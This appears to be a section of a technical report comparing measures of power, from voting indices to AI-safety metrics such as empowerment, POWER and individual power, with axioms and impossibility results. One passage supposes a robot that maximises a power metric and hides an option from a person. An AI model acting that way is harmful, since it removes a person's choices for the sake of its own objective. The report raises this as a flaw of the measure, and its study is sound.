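Felsenthal and Machover think this disqualifies the first two indices. Someone with 20 votes could replace someone with 15 in any winning coalition, and the coalition would still win.

Holler and Napel reply that power itself may fail to increase with votes. In *Local Monotonicity of Power* (Holler and Napel, 2003), they ask whether monotonicity is part of the meaning of power or only a property of some voting bodies. If it is the latter, an index that always satisfies monotonicity cannot show whether a particular body has it. They also observe that anyone who insists on monotonicity above all else could use the voting weights as the measure of power, which would satisfy every such requirement. That measure would have given Luxembourg some power in 1958, when it had none.

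Their best evidence concerns bodies in which voters do not act independently. Suppose a left-wing party and a right-wing party have 40 seats each, a centre party has 20, and a bill needs 51 votes. Any two parties can pass a bill, so the rule alone gives all three the same power. But if the left and the right always oppose each other, the centre decides every vote and has more power than either larger party. Holler and Napel cite a study of the International Monetary Fund, whose member countries vote through 24 groups. When the study took the groups into account, power no longer increased with votes for some countries, including Belgium and India.

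These examples show that actual power need not increase with votes, and Felsenthal and Machover would not deny this. They set out to measure the power a voter has from the rule alone, before anyone knows who agrees with whom. The examples also give little support to the public good index, because it considers only which coalitions win. The table assumes nothing about opinions or alliances, so the voter with 20 votes scores low only because the index ignores coalitions with a surplus member.

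Machover finds no good reason for that decision. Bargainers who divide a fixed prize have a motive to exclude a member they don't need. But if the winners obtain a public good, which each person can enjoy without taking anything from the others, they have nothing to bargain about and no motive to exclude anyone. It can also be unclear which voters the theory would count. With a quota of 4 and weights (3, 2, 1, 1), suppose the first three voters support a bill. The first could have passed it with either of the other two, so the coalition that formed contains two minimal winning coalitions. *The cost of getting local monotonicity* (2014) tries to repair the index by blending it with the Banzhaf index. The blends that satisfy local monotonicity are closer to the Banzhaf index than to the original.

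### What the requirements fail to separate

Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *A critical reappraisal of some voting power paradoxes*, doubt that most of these requirements can separate good measures from bad ones. Holler and Napel describe earlier work in which Laruelle and Valenciano found that measures of success, meaning how often a voter ends up on the winning side, pass the same tests as measures of influence. When the others vote at random, Penrose's formula gives influence as 2r − 1, where r is the success rate, so the two always rise and fall together. A test based only on whether a score should rise or fall therefore cannot distinguish them. The requirement that a voter who is never decisive should score 0 can, because Luxembourg was never decisive in 1958 but had a success rate of 1/2.

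Abizadeh and Vetta accept that requirements can only rule measures out. In their view, nobody has found a set of axioms that are all justified and that together single out one measure, so a measure also needs an argument that it captures what voting power is. They reject the Banzhaf measure because they think it fails to capture this. When three people vote unanimously for a bill under majority rule, none of them is decisive, since the bill would have passed even if any one of them had voted against it. Abizadeh and Vetta argue that all three nevertheless helped cause the result.

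Their recursive measure gives partial credit. In each voting pattern, a voter scores 1 if she is decisive and 0 if she is on the losing side. Otherwise, her score is the average of her scores in the patterns reached when one supporter of the winning side switches without changing the outcome. In a unanimous vote of three, three such switches are possible. Each voter is decisive after two of them and on the losing side after the third, so she scores 2/3. Her average over all eight patterns is also 2/3, which lies between her absolute Banzhaf score of 1/2 and her success rate of 3/4.

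The recursive measure passes the tests for gifts, annexation, vetoes and symmetric quarrels. But it gives a voter credit even when she could not have changed the result alone and her empowerment over it is 0 bits. Anyone who accepts the measure has to agree that power over a vote includes contributing to a result that would have happened anyway.

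## Can one measure meet all the requirements?

None of the five measures meets every requirement from the earlier sections. The table covers each measure in its standard form, with other people's behaviour fixed and the states exactly as listed in the model. "Conditional" means the verdict depends on a choice the analyst makes.

| Requirement | Plain count | Summed reachability | Empowerment | POWER | Individual power |
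|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new option never lowers the score | passed | passed | passed | passed | conditional |
| A new outcome that the agent can bring about at will always raises the score | passed | passed | passed | conditional | conditional |
| Two certain doors beat two coin-toss doors | failed | failed | failed | conditional | passed |
| The formula refers to no goals | passed | passed | passed | failed | failed |
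| The score does not depend on the agent's actual goal | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| Splitting an outcome by chance changes nothing | failed | passed | passed | conditional | conditional |
| Control over a trivial detail adds nothing | failed | failed | failed | conditional | conditional |
| Delaying two situations equally never reverses their ranking | passed | passed | failed | conditional | passed |
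| The agent's mistakes lower the score | failed | failed | failed | failed | passed |
| No goal does better in the lower-ranked situation | failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Most of the conditional verdicts depend on the choice of goals. A new outcome raises POWER only if some goal with positive weight favours it, and raises individual power only if it belongs to a listed goal. The coin on the garden wall affects neither measure if no goal involves it. POWER is higher for two certain doors than for two coin-toss doors when rewards are independent and uniform, but the two are equal when each goal is to reach exactly one place. A new option can lower individual power only if the person is modelled as making mistakes.

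Many of the failures are fixable, but fixing one row often causes a failure in another. For example, setting ζ = 1 stops chance splits from changing individual power, but makes two certain doors no better than two coin-toss doors. Some of the requirements may therefore be incompatible.

### From thirteen axioms to one formula

Heitzig and Potham have made the most thorough attempt to derive a measure from requirements. Their paper of August 2026 starts with six axioms about a person's capability to attain a single goal:

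- C1: Capability depends only on how probable each course of events is if she pursues the goal.
- C2: It is 0 exactly when she has no chance of attaining the goal.
- C3: It is 1 if the goal already holds and less than 1 otherwise.
- C4: If the goal does not hold yet, capability depends only on how likely each level of capability is one step later.
- C5: That dependence is continuous, and better prospects always raise capability.
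- C6: If two situations have the same chance of leading to the same later capability, that shared part does not affect which of them ranks higher.

C4 makes the formula recursive. C5 and C6 resemble the conditions from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility, and they bring in an average. For a goal that does not hold yet, the axioms give

C(now) = F(the average of f(C(next))),

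where f and F are continuous, increasing functions. C2 and C3 settle only the ends of the scale, by requiring F(f(0)) = 0 and F(f(1)) < 1. Heitzig and Potham then take the simplest functions that fit, f(x) = x and F(x) = γx, and describe this as a "pragmatic choice".

Other choices of f and F would change the rankings. For example, f(x) = x² and F(x) = γ√x also satisfy all six axioms, but they give an action that works with probability p a capability of γ√p instead of γp. With ζ = 2 and γ near 1, four doors that each work with probability 0.7 then count as 2.8 certain doors instead of 1.96, so they rank above two certain doors instead of just below. Two coin-toss doors tie with two certain doors. Heitzig and Potham use this last comparison to illustrate their reliability axiom, and say that the person with the certain outcomes should count as more powerful. The axiom still holds under the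 square-root rule, because it concerns capabilities and not probabilities, but it no longer implies that ranking.

Seven more axioms cover how to combine the capabilities for all goals into one score. Heitzig and Potham prove that the seven axioms together lead to log2 of the sum of C^ζ.

| Axiom | In plain words | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| I1, neutrality | Only the list of capabilities matters, not which goal has which | The same function f applies to every goal |
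| I2 | The score is continuous and rises with every capability | f and the outer function F are continuous and increasing |
| I3, independence | A goal with the same capability in two situations does not affect which ranks higher | The score has the form F(sum of f(C)) |
| I4, unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing | f(0) = 0, and F is the same for lists of any length |
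| I5, reliability preference | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | f curves upwards |
| I6, delay invariance | Multiplying all capabilities by the same γ never reverses a ranking | f is a power of C, with an exponent above 1 because of I5 |
| I7, additivity | The scores of two unconnected situations add up | F is a logarithm |

The axioms leave open the exponent ζ, the discount rate γ and the list of goals. The only requirement on the list is that every state belong to at least one goal. Heitzig and Potham hope to obtain a list from what language models have learned about people's goals in general.

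As stated, the additivity axiom conflicts with axioms I2 and I4. Suppose a person has one goal, which already holds, so her list of capabilities is (1). If she is in two unconnected copies of this situation at once, her one joint goal also holds, so the list is again (1). Additivity then requires the score of (1) to be twice itself, so it must be 0. Now suppose she is on a railway platform, a train is about to take her to a town, and her two goals are to be on the platform and to be in the town. Her list is (1, γ). With two copies side by side, being on both platforms has a capability of 1 and being in both towns has a capability of γ. She cannot be on one platform and in the other town, because the trains leave together. I4 lets us drop the impossible goals, which leaves (1, γ) again, so this score must also be 0. But I2 and I4 require (1, γ) to score higher than (1).

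The proof of the logarithm assumes that the capability for a joint goal is the product of the separate capabilities. This is exact only if goals concern final outcomes and delay has no effect. Restricting additivity to such cases fixes the axiom, and Heitzig and Potham already restrict the matching axiom for power over time to one-shot choices. The flaw matters little because a logarithm never changes which of one person's situations ranks higher. Heitzig and Potham had called the outer function "somewhat arbitrary" in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*.

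Published lists of axioms have turned out to be inconsistent before. In 2000 Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu published a way of ranking sets by their worst and best members, based on four axioms. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) recounts that Arlegi showed in 2003 that the ranking violates one of the four. In 2011 Geist and Endriss used a computer search and found that the four axioms contradict each other with as few as four objects, so no ranking satisfies them all.

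### One changed axiom, two voting indices

In voting theory, a single axiom separates the two classical measures. Shapley derived his formula in 1953 for games in general. Dubey showed in 1975 that, for voting rules, four conditions lead to the Shapley–Shubik index and to nothing else:

- A voter who is never decisive scores 0.
- Voters with interchangeable roles score the same.
- Scores transfer between rules. Take two voting rules for the same voters, and form one rule that passes a bill if either of them would and another that passes it if both would. A voter's scores under the two new rules have the same sum as under the two old ones.
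- The scores of all voters add up to 1.

In 1979 Dubey and Shapley replaced only the condition on the total score. They required the scores of n voters to add up to the total number of swings divided by 2^(n − 1). The absolute Banzhaf measure is then the only formula that meets the conditions.

The total determines the formula. When a bill passes exactly if all t members of a group agree, outsiders score 0 and the members all score the same. If the total is 1, each member scores 1/t. Under Dubey and Shapley's condition, each scores 1/2^(t − 1), because a member is decisive only when the other t − 1 all vote yes. The transfer condition then gives the scores for any other rule. In the federal example, a bill passes if the government and the first province agree or if the government and the second province agree. A voter's score is therefore its score when the first pair must agree, plus its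 score when the second pair must agree, minus its score when all three must agree. The government scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 on the Banzhaf measure. Each province scores 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 on the Shapley–Shubik index and 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 on the Banzhaf measure.

A fixed total suits the division of a prize, while a total that varies with the rule suits influence. Choosing between the two conditions therefore presupposes a choice between the two ideas of power that Machover separated. Dubey and Shapley's condition also comes close to stating the Banzhaf formula, because it counts swings. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026), which makes a coalition's probability depend on its cohesion, likewise has separate sets of axioms for the Banzhaf and Shapley sides. It acknowledges that its axioms directly stipulate the power-law form it uses,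 so adding a principle of scale invariance does not strengthen them logically.

A requirement that both the Shapley and Banzhaf values meet cannot help anyone choose between them. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explaining AI systems, includes a principle called counterfactuality, which concerns whether the result would be worse without a given player. In games where every additional player adds something, both values satisfy this principle, as does the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who have formed blocs.

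### Goal-free measures and trivial details

Three requirements on measures of power cannot hold together:

- Strict gain: an agent that gains control over something important gains power.
- Goal-freedom: the formula uses only the states, the actions and the probabilities.
- Indifference to trifles: control over a trivial detail adds nothing.

The coin and the water valve in the garden prove this. A goal-free formula has to score them alike, so if control of the coin adds nothing, neither does control of the valve, which contradicts strict gain. (If strict gain covers every new outcome, however trivial, it contradicts indifference to trifles directly.)

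A measure can meet any two of the requirements without meeting the third. Empowerment meets strict gain and goal-freedom, but not indifference to trifles. POWER meets strict gain and indifference to trifles if every goal ignores the coin and some goals depend on the valve, but it does not meet goal-freedom.

Without strict gain, a goal-free formula can measure almost nothing. Suppose a prisoner in a bare cell receives a coin that she can place either way up. If the formula gives no credit for trivial choices, it must give two reliable outcomes the same score as one. Replacing the coin with a three-sided token gives three outcomes that score too, and adding more sides extends it to any number of outcomes. Because the formula doesn't take goals into account, a thousand doors that she can reliably open must then score the same as a locked cell.

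Economists who rank opportunity sets face the same conflict when options are near-duplicates, and their fixes use information from outside the formula. Pattanaik and Xu later added a measure of similarity between options, defined without using anyone's preferences. An axiom in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) requires freedom to increase when a person's opportunities expand in a "tangible and measurable manner", but not when she merely gains redundant options. Applying it takes a way to value opportunities along several dimensions of welfare.

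Even counting options can involve a hidden assumption about goals. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) uses Pattanaik and Xu's axioms to build a numerical index of freedom for people whose joint choices determine an outcome. It links the index to how highly the outcome ranks in a person's preferences when those preferences are random. For example, if a person is equally likely to have any preference ordering of N outcomes, the best of the n outcomes on her menu has an average rank of (N + 1) / (n + 1), where rank 1 is her favorite. With ten possible outcomes, this is 3.67 for two options and 2.75 for three. The number of options is therefore a good guide to how well people do if their preferences are completely random, but a poor one if nearly everybody wants the same few things.

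### Chance splits and reliability

If capabilities are probabilities, a measure that treats every fine state as a goal cannot both ignore chance splits and satisfy reliability preference. Suppose the wind turns the coin on the garden wall so that it shows heads 60% of the time in one garden and 70% in another. A measure that ignores chance splits gives both gardens the same score as a garden without a coin. But reliability preference ranks the second garden higher, because going from 60:40 to 70:30 moves a capability of 0.1 from the less attainable side of the coin to the more attainable one. This proof does not depend on any particular formula.

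If a measure sums C^ζ over outcomes, splitting one outcome into n equally likely versions multiplies its contribution by n^(1 − ζ). This factor is 1 only if ζ = 1, but reliability preference rules out that value.

The square-root rule avoids the contradiction because the squared capabilities add up to the original probability. But it makes reliability irrelevant when ranking doors with certain outcomes against doors with coin-toss outcomes. An analyst who wants reliability to matter but chance splits not to matter therefore has to define goals on coarser features.

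### Complete rankings overrule some goals

A measure that ranks every pair of situations cannot agree with every goal. If each of two situations has an option outside the convex hull of the other's options, then by the hyperplane separation theorem each situation is strictly better for some goals. Ranking either one first is wrong for the goals that the other serves better, and ranking them equal is wrong for both groups of goals.

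The share of goals that conflict with a measure's ranking varies greatly. Suppose two rooms offer n and m reliable outcomes, all different, and rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ranking the room with n outcomes first then conflicts with a share m / (n + m) of the goals. That share is one in 1,001 when the rooms offer 1,000 outcomes and one outcome, but two in five when they offer three and two.

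*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* compares a wealthy person who cannot leave her house with a poor person who can travel. Which of them has more power depends on the goal, so the paper defines a person's power as a family of values, one for each possible goal, and proves results that hold for all of them. To measure how much power someone has lost as a single number, it uses only the goal she had at the start. This avoids weighting the goals, but by this measure a prisoner who liked her cell from the beginning loses no power by being in it.

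Economists have found a similar conflict in ranking sets of uncertain prospects. Suppose a person will receive one item from a set, without choosing it or knowing the probabilities. Dominance means that adding an item better than everything in a set improves the set, and that adding an item worse than everything in it makes the set worse. Independence means that if one set is strictly better than another, adding the same new item to both never reverses the order. In 1984 Kannai and Peleg proved that no complete and transitive ranking of all sets meets both conditions if there are at least six items.

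The proof first shows that a set ties with the pair made up of its worst and best items. Number the prizes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), and compare {1, 5} with {1, 2, 5}. By dominance {1} is worse than {1, 2}, so adding 5 to both shows that {1, 5} is no better than {1, 2, 5}. Also by dominance {5} is better than {2, 5}, so adding 1 to both shows that it is no worse. The same argument works for any set of three or more. A complete ranking must then place {4} somewhere relative to {2, 5}:

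- If {4} is better, adding 1 to both makes {1, 4} at least as good as {1, 2, 5}, which ties with {1, 5}. But {1, 5} ties with {1, 4, 5}, which is better than {1, 4} by dominance.
- If {4} is not better, {2, 5} is better than {3}. Adding 6 to both makes {2, 5, 6}, which ties with {2, 6}, at least as good as {3, 6}. But {2, 6} ties with {2, 3, 6}, which is worse than {3, 6} by dominance.

Giving up completeness removes this contradiction. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) describes a ranking based on worst and best items that satisfies dominance and independence for every collection of sets, though it may leave some pairs unranked. But *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014) reports another contradiction that needs neither completeness nor dominance. One of its axioms favours small sets over large ones, another requires the union of two sets to be at least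 as good as one of them, and a third concerns replacing an item with a better one. These three are compatible, but adding a very weak form of independence produces the contradiction.

These theorems do not apply directly to power. A larger set is attractive to someone who can choose from it, but here the person does not choose and may find a larger set alarming.

### More options and more mistakes

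Weak monotonicity conflicts with modelling an agent's mistakes if power falls whenever the agent becomes less likely to attain each of her possible goals. Suppose a person sometimes chooses wrongly, whatever her options, and gains an option that serves none of her goals, like the door to the pit. If she sometimes takes it when she would otherwise have chosen correctly, her chance of success falls for every goal, so her power falls even though she has only gained an option.

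Setting ζ = 1 does not help, because individual power falls at any ζ when every capability falls.

Giving up monotonicity also has a drawback. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, a robot that maximised individual power would cut a menu of 20 options to 19, because doing so raises the sum of squared capabilities from 5.282 to 5.284. A person who wanted the removed option would lose a 51% chance of getting it, while someone who wanted any other option would see her chance rise from 51.4% to 52.7%. The sum rises because the axioms allow small gains for many goals to outweigh the complete loss of one.

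Monotonicity would hold again if the person could first rule out any part of the menu without error, because she could then recreate the smaller menu whenever she preferred it. Searching a long catalogue by category works this way. The robot could give her the full list and a reliable filter instead of deciding which options to hide.

### One concept or several?

One response to these conflicts is to treat "power" as a word for several things, each with its own requirements. The measures in this report fall into four groups:

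- What a situation affords, meaning what an agent that made no mistakes could bring about in it. Counting, reachability, empowerment and POWER measure this.
- What a particular agent can do, with its errors and gaps in knowledge. Individual power and POWER_pol measure this.
- What the agent does, such as how much information its actual behaviour carries.
- Its share relative to others, as in the normalised Banzhaf index.

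Ruiz-Serra and colleagues support such a division. They treat the quantities in their chain of bounds as answers to different questions, and say that none of these quantities is "the amount of control the human exerted".

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines power differently for a person and for the AI adviser whose suggestions she sometimes follows. Her power is what she can secure whatever the adviser says, and the adviser's power is how far it can move events from the course they would otherwise take. Suppose she follows its advice 30% of the time in the two-door room. She can guarantee a 0.7 chance of reaching whichever place she chooses, and the adviser can shift the probabilities by 0.3. If the adviser always helps, she gets what she wants every time, but her guaranteed chance remains 0.7. The paper argues that using one notion for both would be inadequate,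 because it might credit the adviser with the person's own resourcefulness. The ability to destroy things counts towards the adviser's power, although it would help the adviser attain few goals of its own.

The opposing view is that power is a single concept with adjustable parameters, and the same paper offers a good basis for this view. A situation gives an agent a set of possible futures, and enlarging the set never reduces power. Every measure that satisfies this condition summarises the same set. Turner and colleagues' POWER averages over goals, while empowerment measures how distinguishable the futures are. On this view, an analyst's choice of goal distribution or discount rate changes how power is summarised but leaves the concept the same.

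The view has a limit even among measures of what a situation makes possible, because two summaries of the same set can differ in kind. For example, one room has the two coin-toss doors, and another has four doors that each lead to their own place half the time and otherwise to one of the other three at random. In both rooms, an agent's best chance of reaching each of the four places is 0.5. But empowerment is 1 bit in the first room and 0.21 bits in the second. No formula that uses only the best chance of reaching each place can reproduce that difference, whatever its parameters.

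Given these conflicts, the most defensible position is that there are a few distinct concepts of power and that at least the first two need parameters. Separating the concepts removes the conflict over mistakes, because a new option never reduces what a situation makes possible, although it can reduce what a particular person manages to do there. It also explains why a voter can gain influence and lose a share of the total. The other three conflicts, over the coin and the valve, the chance splits, and the incomparable rooms, remain because they arise within a single concept, even for a perfect chooser. To resolve them, the analyst has to decide which goals count and how much, so parameters are unavoidable.

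A critic might object that the weighting of goals should not be left to the analyst, because it can reverse a ranking. When two situations are incomparable, an analyst can make POWER rank either one higher by putting all the weight on goals that favour it. Price indices have the same problem. If rent is lower in one city and food is cheaper in another, the basket of goods determines which city is more expensive. People still speak of one cost of living because statisticians base the basket on surveys of what households buy.

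A measure of people's power could similarly weight goals according to evidence. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing their plain sum over goals with an average that uses a changing estimate of what the person wants. The faster the estimate adapts, the more their robot would resemble an assistant that serves the person's current goal. But if the weights follow one person too closely, the prisoner gains power by coming to like her cell. Weights based on what people in many circumstances have wanted would not have that effect.
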